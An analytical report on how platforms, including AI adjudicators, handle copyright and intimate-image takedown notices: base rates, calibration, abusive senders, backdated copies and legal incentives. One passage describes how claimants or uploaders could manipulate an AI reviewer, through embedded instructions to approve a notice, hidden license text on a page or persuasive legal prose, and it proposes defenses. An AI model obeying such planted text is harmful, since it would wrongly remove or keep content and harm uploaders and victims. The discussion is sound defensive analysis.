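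Models can also be confident when none of the available answers is right. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose the correct legal holding from a list or abstain. When the list contained no correct holding, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Making it abstain below a confidence of 0.90 removed many of these errors, but the researchers point out that finding such a cutoff requires cases with known answers. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7% of legal cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%.

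### Why calibration fails on new kinds of notice

A platform can correct a system's probabilities by comparing them with outcomes. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a number chosen to fit past cases. If that number is 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. But the correction depends on the cases used to fit it, and the kinds of notices platforms receive change over time. YouTube now receives complaints about AI likenesses, and language models let people without lawyers write polished claims, so good legal prose is weaker evidence of a sound claim than it used to be.

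Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that labeled old cases and unlabeled new ones aren't enough to guarantee good calibration on the new ones. Suppose the system gives every new notice a 0.75 chance of being well founded, and the notices would look the same whether 75% or 25% of them were. Correcting the rating to 0.5 would leave it off by 0.25 either way, and any other correction would be off by more in one of the two situations.

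They also tested corrections on 13 models that graded answers in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and summarization. A standard correction fitted in one area did harm in 34% of the cases where it was applied to another. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labeled cases from the new area did harm in 9%. Most of the models were small, and none of the tasks involved notices. Still, having people decide even a small random sample of each new kind of notice is probably worth the cost.

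A wrong base rate can cause the same failure. Suppose a notice has a feature that is six times as common in unfounded notices as in well-founded ones. If 96% of notices are well founded, the feature lowers the odds that this one is well founded from 24:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. If only half are well founded, the same feature lowers the probability to 0.14. A system that learned its base rate from bulk senders could therefore badly overrate notices from individuals. Saka's experiment included a method that assumed 89.8% of cases were violations, when the true share in the sample was 50%. The calibration error rose to about 0.46 for both models.

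### What an agent adds

An agent can replace some guesses with evidence. It can open the page, compare the two works, and check when each was published. It can also ask the parties for what only they have, such as license details from the uploader or proof of ownership from the claimant. Kath and colleagues describe conversational agents that collect an uploader's context and rebuttal and summarize them for a human reviewer, though they discuss this as part of an appeal after the decision.

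Asking uploaders for a license before deciding could prevent many errors. Suppose a system rates 100 notices at a 0.90 probability of infringement and, as in the parody case, counts a wrongful removal as 4 units of harm and a wrongful retention as 1. Removing all 100 videos would cause ten wrongful removals, or 40 units of harm. Now suppose those ten uploaders all have licenses and seven send them when asked. The system keeps those seven videos and removes the rest, which leaves three wrongful removals, or 12 units. If waiting for replies does a tenth of the harm of a full wrongful retention, the delay adds 9 units for the 90 infringing videos. The total is 21 units, about half the original harm.

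This works less well for intimate images. A victim can't produce a document showing that she did not consent, and contacting the uploader may alert the person who is abusing her. An uploader who has a signed release from an adult performer can send it, but the Take It Down Act gives the platform only 48 hours to act. Uploaders and claimants can also forge documents, so a reply is evidence but is not conclusive.

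Anyone who writes a page or message that an agent reads can try to mislead it. A claimant could write in the notice that a court has already upheld the claim, or include an instruction to approve it. An uploader could hide text on the page stating that the work is licensed. *ClaimMirage* (2026) studies a related weakness, in which claims inside a web address affect a model's judgment of whether the address is a threat, even though those claims are not evidence of who owns the address.

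Ordinary, polished legal writing may be enough to sway a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment with the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o gave 85 and 90 points to answers by two other models and rated their logic and use of legal provisions very highly. The human examiners found many legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o had missed, even though it had the marking criteria and the correct analysis.

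A platform can limit the influence of a notice's wording by having the AI system treat statements in the notice as claims to check. It can also run the case a second time without the sender's arguments. If the decision changes but the checkable facts stay the same, the wording has influenced the result, and the platform should send the notice to a person.

### Whether reviewers correct the model

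Sending a doubtful notice to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer catches the model's mistakes. Saka's tuned system sent 96.3% of the cases it would have gotten wrong to human review, compared with 72.1% for an untuned version, but the study did not measure how many of those errors a reviewer would have corrected.

The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues on reports of illegal posts gives some idea. These are the shares of participants who chose the correct legal provision:

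| What participants saw | AI advice correct | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a short rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the advice was wrong, more than half of the people who saw a single suggestion also chose wrongly. The most harmful suggestions named a provision close to the correct one. A model will often make similar errors on takedown notices, such as confidently finding infringement in a case of fair use.

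If the advice is correct with probability *r*, participants who see one suggestion do better overall only when

0.867*r* + 0.46(1 − *r*) > 0.82*r* + 0.74(1 − *r*)

which means *r* must be above about 0.86. The difference when the advice was correct was not statistically significant, so the true break-even point could be higher. Reviewers mostly see the notices about which the system is least sure, so its advice on those will often be less reliable than this. The platform should then show them arguments on both sides.

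The figures also suggest that a platform can easily overrate its reviewers. If the model's advice is right 95% of the time and reviewers see one suggestion, they will choose correctly in about 85% of all cases, even though they catch fewer than half of the model's errors. To find out whether reviewers correct the model, the platform has to test them on cases where the model is wrong.

Showing people arguments on both sides did not make them more restrained. When the wrong suggestion was an overly broad provision, 91.7% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that careful classification prevents over-removal.

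The participants were members of the public, who took a median of between three and four minutes per decision. Professional reviewers know the rules better but may have much less time for each notice.

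## False and abusive notices

The mistaken notices that Urban and colleagues found in 2013 mostly looked like the product of crude software. Nobody seems to have designed them to get past a reviewer, but some senders do design notices for that purpose. An abusive notice is one whose sender knows it is unfounded or does not care. Other unfounded notices come from people who sincerely think they are right. A platform needs to tell these senders apart because they affect the base rate differently, and a remedy that stops one may not affect another.

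### Who sends unfounded notices

Careless senders have real rights to protect but a poor way of finding copies. Topple Track, a monitoring service belonging to the music company Symphonic Distribution, sent false infringement claims against news organizations, law professors, musicians and EFF. The company apologized, but EFF doubted that making the software skip certain domains would solve the problem, because so many errors suggested a bad search algorithm and little quality control. The more notices a careless sender contributes, the more it lowers the base rate. If one firm sends half of a platform's notices and gets 10% of them wrong, those errors alone lower the base rate by five percentage points. The errors also tend to repeat, because one bad search term can produce the same mistake hundreds of times. A reviewer who has found one can often reject the rest together.

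Firms paid by the number of notices they send have a reason to send them even when there is nothing to remove, and once software writes the notices, an extra one costs almost nothing. If a platform receives 1,000 notices a month, 900 of them valid, and one such firm adds 1,000 invalid ones, the base rate of valid notices falls from 90% to 45%.

A single false notice may be enough to remove lawful criticism. Trendacosta (2026), in *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges*, calls copyright claims a shortcut for institutions, companies and public figures who want true reports, parodies or opinions taken down. In June 2026 a sender using the name DRF Corporation, which had filed more than 10,000 requests, told Google that a Press Gazette article had been copied from a Reddit post. The article criticized Clickout Media, which works on search rankings for casinos, and the Reddit post was on an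 unrelated subject. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, reports that the article immediately disappeared from Google's results. It was the second Press Gazette story about the company to be removed this way. Google restored both after a few days but never notified Press Gazette, which learned of the removals from search specialists following the story.

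Such senders barely change a platform's overall base rate of valid notices, but they can sharply lower the rate for the material they target. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 notices, 95% of them valid. Only 200 concern news articles, and half of those are valid. Another 300 fraudulent notices against news articles would lower the overall base rate from 95% to 94.7%, but the rate for news articles from 50% to 20%. A system that relied on the overall rate would initially give each fraudulent notice about a 95% chance of being valid.

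Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, says most of the trademark complaints it sees come from owners trying to suppress criticism of their brands. In the second half of 2024, it removed content in response to 57 of 1,044 trademark notices.

Some people also send false notices for hire. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a lawsuit by the publisher of The Dog Book, a line of photo books about dog breeds. The publisher accuses a rival of hiring a vendor who gets accounts banned. The vendor allegedly sent Meta takedown notices in the publisher's own name, then offered to withdraw them and identify his client if the publisher took its pages down for 30 hours so that he could collect his fee.

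### Enforcity's notices to WordPress.com

WordPress.com received 2,431 copyright notices from July to December 2025, 20% more than in the same months of 2024, and rejected 86% of them outright. According to Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), one company, Enforcity, sent 838 notices that staff could not act on, 34% of all notices received. Automattic describes Enforcity's notices as AI-generated and aimed at content that did not exist.

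Steve Blythe, Automattic's head of policy and process, said the notices began around August 2025 and were purportedly sent to protect creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult content. Some pointed to empty pages, and others to search URLs with the keywords already filled in that returned no results. Staff read such notices by hand to screen for abuse, which took time away from genuine complaints. Automattic contacted Enforcity several times from September onward and received assurances, but it still received hundreds of notices in January 2026. The notices then stopped, at least for a while.

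Automattic suspects that payment per report explains most of this behavior. Enforcity advertises a monthly subscription starting at $29, which brings in nothing extra per notice, but it also advertises that it has removed more than 350 million infringements, and big totals may attract customers. Enforcity attributed the rejections to technical problems with URLs and said it was improving its checks. It was also reviewing whether somebody had sent notices in its name without permission. In its defense, it cited a 95.6% removal rate at Google, which could mean that its notices to Google are accurate or that Google rarely refuses.

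Without Enforcity's notices, WordPress.com would have removed something in about 21% of cases instead of 14%. The 21% rate is closer to the 27% that Automattic has recorded across 123,211 notices since 2014. Automattic does not seem to have published figures for the first half of 2026.

### What a low base rate does to removals

Take a system that upholds 90% of valid notices and 10% of invalid ones, and give it 1,000 notices. The results depend heavily on how many of them are valid:

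| Outcome per 1,000 notices | 95% valid | 50% valid | 14% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid notices upheld | 855 | 450 | 126 |
| Invalid notices upheld (wrongful removals) | 5 | 50 | 86 |
| Valid notices refused (wrongful retentions) | 95 | 50 | 14 |
| Share of removals that are wrongful | 0.6% | 10% | 41% |

For a base rate *b*, the last row is 0.1(1 − *b*) / (0.1(1 − *b*) + 0.9*b*). The system has the same error rates in every column. A platform that tested it on notices from established film studios and found that fewer than one removal in 100 was wrongful would learn almost nothing about how it would perform on a large volume of mostly invalid notices.

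The system is nine times as likely to uphold a valid notice as an invalid one, so a verdict in the claimant's favor multiplies the odds that the notice is valid by nine. If 14% of notices are valid, a favorable verdict raises the probability to only 59%, well short of the 80% threshold for removing a parody. It reaches that threshold only if more than about 31% of notices are valid. For an intimate image, the threshold is 5%, so a favorable verdict is enough to justify removal even if fewer than one report in 100 is genuine.

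All of this assumes that the system accepts only one in ten invalid notices. People who forge evidence do damage mainly by raising that share, whereas volume senders do it mainly by lowering the base rate. If half of the invalid notices succeed, 2.8% of removals are wrongful at a base rate of 95%, and 77% are at a base rate of 14%.

### Why 14% is not the share of valid notices

WordPress.com's 14% removal rate is not the share of its notices that were valid, which nobody has measured. Automattic's definitions for the second half of 2024 show how much the two can differ. It received 2,016 notices, removed something in response to 16% of them, rejected 75% as incomplete and rejected 8% as abusive, meaning that they targeted fair use, material that copyright doesn't cover, or works whose ownership the sender misrepresented.

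The sender of an incomplete notice may have left out required information but still had a right to the removal. Automattic also counts some duplicates as incomplete, including repeat notices about material it has already taken down. The base rate for 2024 was about 91% if every incomplete notice was well founded, and 16% or lower if none was. It could be lower because the 16% includes some complete notices against sites that Automattic suspended for other reasons, such as spam. It also includes notices as successful even if only one of their links came down.

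Enforcity's notices narrow the range for the second half of 2025. A notice about content that doesn't exist can't be well founded, so the base rate was at most about 66%. At that rate, about 5% of the example system's removals would be wrongful. Even if the base rate was 14%, the 41% figure would be too high, because upholding a notice against an empty page removes nothing. With about 345 such notices in every 1,000, the system would make about 52 wrongful removals instead of 86, and 29% of its removals would be wrongful.

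Removal rates also vary widely between platforms. In 2020, WordPress.com rejected 83% of notices and Reddit 27%, while Google rejected roughly 10% of requests and Bing less than 0.5%, according to TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year* (2021). Reddit removed 55% of the 465,803 items that notices identified in the first half of 2026, according to Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. Some platforms count notices and others count links or posts. Platforms also attract different senders and probably examine notices with different degrees of care, so readers can't tell from the published totals how much each factor contributes.

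A low removal rate can make a sender look much worse than it is. Van der Sar found in Google's raw data that 80% to 94% of the links that Aylo, Pornhub's parent company, has reported each month since May 2026 were not in Google's index. On one adult site, Google removed 1% of the 194 million reported URLs because 98% were not indexed. Aylo may be right that nearly all of these URLs lead to pirate pages, but an AI adjudicator that learned from removals alone would class it with Enforcity.

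### Copied, backdated articles

People who want an article gone have found a way to manufacture proof. Techdirt's *Fake Entities Are Still Abusing The DMCA Takedown Process* describes the steps:

1. The sender sets up a website and pastes the unwanted article into it.
2. The sender gives the copy a date earlier than the original's.
3. The sender tells Google that the original infringes the copy.

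The senders used company names such as Ventucky Media Corporation and Yan Media, and some wanted Google to drop court records from Harris County, Texas.

Comparing the two pages is the check that works best on ordinary notices, but it fails when a fraudster backdates a copy, because the pages match almost perfectly and the printed dates favor the fraudster. The system therefore needs dates that the sender doesn't control, such as when a search engine first crawled each page, when the domain was registered, or when a web archive first saved a copy. None of these is conclusive, since a fraudster can buy an old domain. Matching tools have the same weakness. Van der Sar mentions scammers who allegedly used backdating to claim other creators' videos through Meta's Rights Manager, a tool that lets owners claim copies of their videos.

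Researchers can study false and abusive takedown notices through Lumen, an archive that Wendy Seltzer founded in 2002 under the name Chilling Effects. By the end of 2021 it held over 18 million notices covering close to 4.5 billion URLs, according to Lumen's *About Us*. Lumen's staff do not check who sent a notice or whether its claim is right. Google, the largest contributor, shares copies of notices whether or not it acted on them, so finding a notice in Lumen doesn't prove that anything was removed.

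Lumen holds only what companies choose to give it, and many give little or nothing. It lists YouTube, Reddit, Twitter and Automattic among the companies not currently sending notices. Automattic used to share only removal requests from governments, so its records would not have shown Enforcity's notices. Meta shares only some orders from governments and courts. Lumen is therefore much better for studying search engines than sites that host material. Its staff remove email addresses and phone numbers, and Google withholds the names of people who complain of defamation. Lumen generally gives researcher credentials only for journalism, academic work or policy research that will lead to something public. Anyone without credentials can open one full notice per email address every 24 hours, according to Lumen's *Researchers*, so a blogger facing 50 notices would need weeks to read them all with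 one address.

Lumen's researchers searched for this kind of deliberate fraud and counted 33,988 notices sent to Google about articles between June 2019 and January 2022. Google refused 99.2% of them, and about 300 succeeded, according to a summary by York University. That is a much better record than the example system's 10%, and it suggests that Google recognized the pattern. But researchers also find fraud by its pattern, so their count may miss the most convincing forgeries, which are the most likely to succeed. Fraudsters can also improve their chances by sending repeated requests. Waugh's sources in the search industry say that rogue operators send several requests against the same article and sometimes get it removed more than once. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, independent of the others, 50 attempts give a 33% chance of at least one removal.

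### Google's lawsuit

Google (2023) sued two men living in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, in federal court in California. It accused them of sending fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 URLs and suspected them of sending thousands more. According to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*, they allegedly used fabricated names, and many of their targets were other people's T-shirt shops. People can profit from using false notices to remove competitors from search results, as well as critics.

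The complaint asked for damages and an injunction. Neither man responded, and by the time Google applied for default judgment it was no longer seeking money, as TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reports. Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the judgment on September 27, 2024, in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024). The order permanently bars the two men from sending Google copyright notices based on false claims of ownership. It also bars them from opening Google accounts, promoting their websites or products through Google, using Google's services to harm others, or helping anyone else do these things.

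Google won, but the case took more than ten months and nobody contested the evidence. The order is also hard to enforce against people abroad who are willing to invent names. It can help Google act against accounts it traces to these two men, but it is unlikely to stop anyone else.

### Judging senders by their record

A platform can learn a great deal from what a sender has done before. A simple estimate starts every sender at the same probability and lets evidence gradually replace it. With a starting probability of *s* that counts for as much as ten past notices, a sender with *v* valid notices out of *n* gets

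(10*s* + *v*) / (10 + *n*)

If *s* is 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.17 for a sender whose first 20 notices are all invalid, and to about 0.006 for one with 838 invalid notices. It rises to about 0.96 for a firm with 960 valid notices out of 1,000. The system can use this estimate when it assigns a probability to the sender's next notice.

A sender's record has to be based on notices that a person has checked, including a random sample of those the system granted. Otherwise the platform will trust senders because it granted their earlier notices, even if those notices were invalid. Enforcity could cite a 95.6% removal rate at Google while WordPress.com was rejecting hundreds of its notices.

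Platforms also have to match each record to the right sender. The dog-book vendor allegedly filed notices in his target's name, and Waugh thinks someone else may have been using DRF's name. If a platform scores senders by unverified names, an impostor can take advantage of another sender's good record or damage it, and someone with a bad record can start again under a new name.

Most victims of NCII have no record of past notices. If a platform responds to throwaway accounts by lowering the starting probability *s* to 0.03 for all newcomers, even a true first report of an intimate image starts below the removal threshold of 0.05. The platform could avoid this by setting *s* separately for each kind of complaint and having a person review first-time reports of intimate images while the images are hidden.

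Keeping a record of which articles false notices have targeted burdens honest senders less. When a platform restores an article after a false notice, it can require a person to approve any later notice against that article. That would hinder repeat attacks like those Waugh describes without asking anything of new claimants.

### Fast channels for trusted senders

Platforms often give established rightsholders a faster way to report infringement. Google built its trusted program partly because large senders wanted tools for reporting URLs in bulk, while small ones needed a simple form, according to its account for the American Bar Association. Cloudflare also gives rightsholders a direct reporting channel. Copyright reports to the company rose from 11,508 in the second half of 2024 to 124,872 in the first half of 2025, and the share it acted on rose from 12% to 44%, according to Cloudflare.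 Only four counter-notices followed. These totals cover every sender, so they don't measure the direct channel's accuracy. Cloudflare also doesn't count a report as acted on if it had already dealt with the content.

A fast channel works only if the platform keeps checking the senders who use it. Otherwise a sender can qualify by sending good notices and then become careless, and its errors will receive the least scrutiny.

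Individuals may also get slower service if staff spend their time on the trusted firms. In the first half of 2025, Cloudflare received 49 reports of NCII and acted on 15, while it received nearly 125,000 reports about copyright. A platform could open a fast channel for helplines that support victims, since they can check reports and vouch for them. The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline already gets most of the images it reports taken down. But victims shouldn't have to go through a helpline to get a fair hearing, because some won't want to tell anyone else.

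### Identity checks

Waugh points out that a sender can ask Google to remove a page without proving who they are. Requiring proof would make it harder to invent companies, impersonate a rival or return under a new name. It would do little about firms that use their own names but are careless or are paid by the number of notices they send.

Identity checks would reduce the privacy of people who send honest notices. A woman reporting an intimate image would have to send an identity document, perhaps with a photograph of her face, to a company that has just published her picture against her will. Someone who fears a violent partner may reasonably refuse. Copyright notices already carry some of this risk, because Lumen, a public archive of notices, generally displays the rightsholder's name. A victim who took the picture herself has good reason to send a copyright notice, which worked far better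 than X's own reporting route in Qiwei and colleagues' test, but her name could then appear in the archive. Lumen does show the addresses of sites known to host such images only to its affiliated researchers.

The check can be lighter when delay does more harm. For an intimate image, confirming a working email address or phone number would slow mass fraud without revealing a legal name to the uploader. For a claim that a newspaper copied an unknown company's article, the platform can reasonably ask for proof that the company exists.

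### Deposits and slower queues

A platform could also ask for a small deposit and return it if the notice succeeds. At $2 each, Enforcity's 838 notices would have cost the sender $1,676, an expense that high-volume senders would notice. But someone trying to hide a damaging news story would pay $2, so a deposit would do least to deter the notices that most harm public debate.

A deposit would also punish honest people. A system that refuses 10% of valid notices would keep the deposits paid on them. A victim who found her image at 300 addresses would need $600 before anyone reviewed her notices. Under US law, a platform probably could not require payment for a copyright notice, because section 512 lists what the notice must contain and a fee is not on the list.

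A slower queue costs the sender no money, and Seng's proposal to use one for persistently careless senders would be appropriate for firms like Topple Track. The delay should depend on a sender's past errors, not a lack of history. Otherwise, victims reporting for the first time would wait behind firms that report millions of links. Nonconsensual intimate images need a fast queue because the Take It Down Act sets a 48-hour deadline. Abusers would then try to label other complaints as reports of such images to jump ahead, but software can easily detect when a page contains no images.

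### Penalties

Section 512(f) allows damages for knowing misrepresentation, but courts seldom award them. *A 512(f) Case Leads to a Rare Damages Award*, on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses a 2020 judgment against someone who did not defend the case. The judgment included about $52,000 in fees and costs and was one of the largest awards ever made under the section, but Goldman, a law professor, doubts that the winner will collect any of it. EFF describes two lawsuits that Automattic joined over notices against Retraction Watch, a site that covers withdrawn scientific papers, and against a student journalist. The student journalist's case led to an award of about $25,000, also against someone who did not defend the case.

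Careless senders face even less legal risk. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, September 2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that a copyright holder may send a notice based on a sincere belief, even an unreasonable and self-serving one. EFF represents the journalists, who run Channel 781 News, and plans to appeal.

A platform can impose its own penalties much faster. Google warns that it may restrict future complaints from people who misuse its form for reporting counterfeit goods. Such a restriction is effective against a firm that needs its reputation, less effective against a fraudster who opens a new account every week, and harmful to a victim who makes mistakes. Someone reporting dozens of copies of her own picture may include pages where the picture is already gone, or report the same page twice. If the platform counts those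 as false notices and blocks her, she loses her quickest way of getting the remaining copies removed.

The Take It Down Act sets no penalty for false reports, which spares frightened victims a legal threat but leaves platforms to deter abusers on their own. Platforms can first warn a sender and explain the error, as Automattic did with Enforcity, and restrict only those who keep sending false notices. Someone restricted for false copyright claims should still be able to report an intimate image.

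## How the law makes one error more expensive than the other

The law penalizes people who send false notices, and it also imposes costs on platforms for their own decisions. A platform that wants to save money will respond to those costs, even where they don't match the harm its errors do to uploaders, claimants and the public.

### The platform's share of each cost

In the removal formula, *W* and *K* are total costs, no matter who bears them. Suppose the platform itself bears a share *x* of the cost of a wrongful removal and a share *y* of the cost of a wrongful retention. If it looks only at its own costs, it removes material when

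*p* > *xW* / (*xW* + *yK*)

If *x* and *y* are equal, they cancel out, and the platform uses the right threshold even if it bears only 1% of each cost. For a parody, where *W* = 4, *K* = 1 and the right threshold is 0.80, unequal shares have a large effect:

| Platform's share of *W* | Platform's share of *K* | Platform's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.29 |
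| 1% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.98 |

Suppose a platform that bears 1% of *W* and all of *K* receives 100 notices against parodies, each with a 60% chance of being well founded. Granting them all costs the platform 1.6 and refusing them all costs it 60, so it grants them. The total cost to everyone is then 160, but it would have been 60 if the platform had refused them all.

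Unequal shares of the costs also make human review look like a waste of money to the platform. A perfect review of a parody is worth up to 0.8 when all the costs count. To this platform it is worth at most 0.04 × 1 / (0.04 + 1), or about 0.04, so a review that costs 0.2 is never worth the money.

Cheap software only partly changes this. If an AI check costs 0.001 and is right 90% of the time, the platform gains by using it on notices with a probability between about 0.006 and 0.26. The platform would catch many plainly unfounded notices. But it would remove, without checking, any parody rated between 0.26 and 0.80, although keeping the parody would do less harm overall.

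In practice, platforms don't follow the formula this strictly, because uploaders are their customers and mistakes can embarrass the platform. But WordPress.com's high rejection rate is only weak evidence of this, because a platform takes little legal risk when it ignores a notice that doesn't identify the work or the material.

### What US copyright law charges a platform

Under section 512, a platform that removes material in good faith owes the uploader nothing if it handles any counter-notice properly. A platform that refuses a valid notice can lose its protection from damages for that material. According to the Congressional Research Service, a copyright owner who wins in court can claim $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. These sums don't depend on what the owner lost, so the platform's share of *K* can exceed 100%.

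The safe harbor matters to a platform only if a court might otherwise award damages, and *Cox v. Sony* made such awards much less likely. Music companies sued Cox, an internet access provider, in 2018, alleging that its subscribers had illegally downloaded thousands of works and that Cox had kept serving customers it knew to be repeat infringers. Cox could not use the safe harbor because it had no reasonable policy for closing such accounts. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

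The Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, and seven joined an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas that limits this kind of liability to companies that encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Ochoa points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that appeals courts had applied a broader test for more than 50 years, under which a company could be liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

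The music companies had argued that the safe harbor would have no effect if providers had no duty to act against repeat infringers. The majority answered that the safe harbor is only a defense and creates no liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, warned that providers now have little reason to follow the DMCA. Mass Law Blog reports that she noted Cox's own lawyer had conceded the safe harbor would not "do anything at all" under such a rule.

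Invented figures show how far such a ruling could move a threshold. Suppose a lawful parody is worth $2 to a platform in advertising and goodwill, and an infringing one could cost it $30,000 in damages. If one wrongful retention in 1,000 ended in a judgment, each would have an expected cost of $30, and the platform's threshold would be 2/32, or about 0.06. If the ruling cut the chance to one in 100,000, the expected cost would fall to 30 cents and the threshold would rise to 2/2.30, or about 0.87. The harm each error does to parodists or studios would be the same in both cases.

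The real change is probably smaller. A company can still be liable if it profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. The appeals court cleared Cox on this point because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online, but a site that sells advertising beside pirated films has a weaker defense. Many large platforms also depend on licenses from studios and record labels, and they operate in countries where the ruling does not apply. Reddit's copyright removals rose in the first half of 2026 while its bans of repeat infringers fell, according to Van der Sar. Weaker legal pressure might explain the fall in bans, but the ruling came halfway through that period and no evidence links the two.

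Under the lower courts' approach, too, a provider's own losses could be smaller than the total harm from its decision. *Observations on Cox v. Sony*, a commentary by a supporter of research libraries' position, notes that a provider might have had to disconnect a whole library to avoid liability for one reader's downloads. The provider would have lost one customer, but everyone who used the library would have lost internet access there. Congress could still rewrite the rules, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that it might make some of the DMCA's requirements mandatory.

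### Fifty images on X

In the audit by Qiwei and colleagues, X removed all 25 images reported under copyright law and none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity. In 2024, when the test ran, the DMCA backed the copyright reports, but only X's own policy backed the others. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," lead author Qiwei Li told Hindi (2026) in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

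The researchers tried to keep everything else the same. They generated pictures of five women, posted each picture ten times and reported five copies by each route. The posting accounts were all new, followed similar topics and used the same hashtags. The two kinds of report began with almost identical sentences.

The most important remaining difference may be identification. X asked for an official ID on its nudity form, and for a street address and a legal declaration on its copyright form. The women did not exist, so X may have ignored the nudity reports because it could not confirm who had sent them. The copyright reports were also longer, because X had answered a brief one in a trial run by asking for more information. Legal pressure is still a likely explanation for so large a gap, but this design cannot separate its effect from that of the forms.

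The test is also smaller than it seems, because X tended to remove all the reported copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 reports may amount to only five decisions. If 25 independent reports all fail, the true removal rate is probably below about 11%, but with only five it could be as high as 45%. All five women were white and looked between 25 and 35, and the posts averaged about eight views each. The audit therefore can't show how X treats other victims or widely shared images, or how other platforms handle reports.

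The audit also found errors in the opposite direction. US copyright law protects only human authorship, so five invented women almost certainly owned no copyright in AI-generated pictures. By the definition used here, all 25 of X's removals were wrongful, and X temporarily suspended five accounts because of them. Had the women been real, they would have deserved the removals, but for a reason the copyright reports did not mention.

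### Forty-eight hours and $53,088

Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove reported nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. PolicyRisk's *Notice and Removal of Nonconsensual Intimate Visual Depictions* reproduces the relevant part of the statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties and can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

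A platform that removes an image in good faith, based on facts that make its unlawful publication "apparent," is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. A system that grants every report without reviewing it might not meet that condition, but uploaders seldom win lawsuits over removals. The Act doesn't require the platform to offer an appeal or accept a counter-notice.

The platform's threshold depends as much on the chance of being penalized as on the size of the penalty. Suppose that wrongly removing a lawful adult image costs the platform $5. If the FTC penalized one wrongful retention in 560, each would cost the platform about $95 on average, and the threshold would be 0.05, the same as in the earlier example of an intimate image. If the FTC penalized one in 20, the threshold would be about 0.002, and the platform would grant nearly every report. If the FTC never penalized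 anyone, the Act would give the platform no financial reason to remove anything.

The platform must also remove copies of a reported file. This spares a victim from having to report the same file again on that site, but it also means that one mistaken decision on a false report can remove every copy of a performer's lawful clip. A platform can reduce the damage by hiding the file at once and using the rest of the 48 hours to check it. But if the reviewer decides that the performer consented, the platform must choose between removing the clip at no cost and keeping it, which could cost $53,088.

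It is still unclear whether the Act requires platforms to remove deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court could find that they need not, because the criminal provisions distinguish "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries" and the removal duty mentions only the former. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which is good support for the opposite reading. Courts may also have to decide whether the removal duty violates the First Amendment, and whether Section 230, the law that protects platforms from many claims over their users' posts, limits the FTC's power. Congress is considering a bill on reporting deepfakes, which cleared a Senate committee in June 2026.

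### What the FTC has done so far

The FTC (2026) opened a complaint website when enforcement began. Shortly before, it had sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. National Law Review reports that the agency urged platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and suggested giving each request its own tracking record. Such records would help victims show when the 48 hours began.

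The day after enforcement began, the FTC announced warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The agency said the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. The FTC also said in the letters that they were not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law.

In late September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells victims to complain to the FTC if a platform neither removes the images nor responds within 48 hours. The agency does not seem to have announced a penalty against any company under the Act. Platforms will learn from the first cases how likely a penalty is, and how the agency treats a platform that investigated a report carefully but reached the wrong conclusion.

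The FTC's complaint site accepts complaints about images that stay up and about platforms with no removal process, but not about wrongful removals, such as the takedown of a performer's lawful video. If the agency judges the Act by these complaints, it will learn about wrongful retentions but not wrongful removals.

### European limits on automatic blocking

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive goes further than US law in requiring removal. (It is separate from the DSA's Article 17, which concerns statements of reasons.) It makes large content-sharing platforms directly liable for infringing uploads unless they have made their best efforts to get a license and to block works that rightsholders have identified. After a well-supported notice, they must also remove the material and try to keep it from returning. A platform that acts only after receiving notices therefore risks liability,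 unlike under section 512.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the blocking duties, arguing that they would force platforms to filter speech before publication. In *Poland v Parliament* (C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the court agreed that the duties restrict freedom of expression, because the largest platforms can meet them only with automatic tools. It upheld them because the directive contains safeguards. Article 17 requires platforms to make their best efforts to block infringing material, but it requires them to ensure that lawful material stays available.

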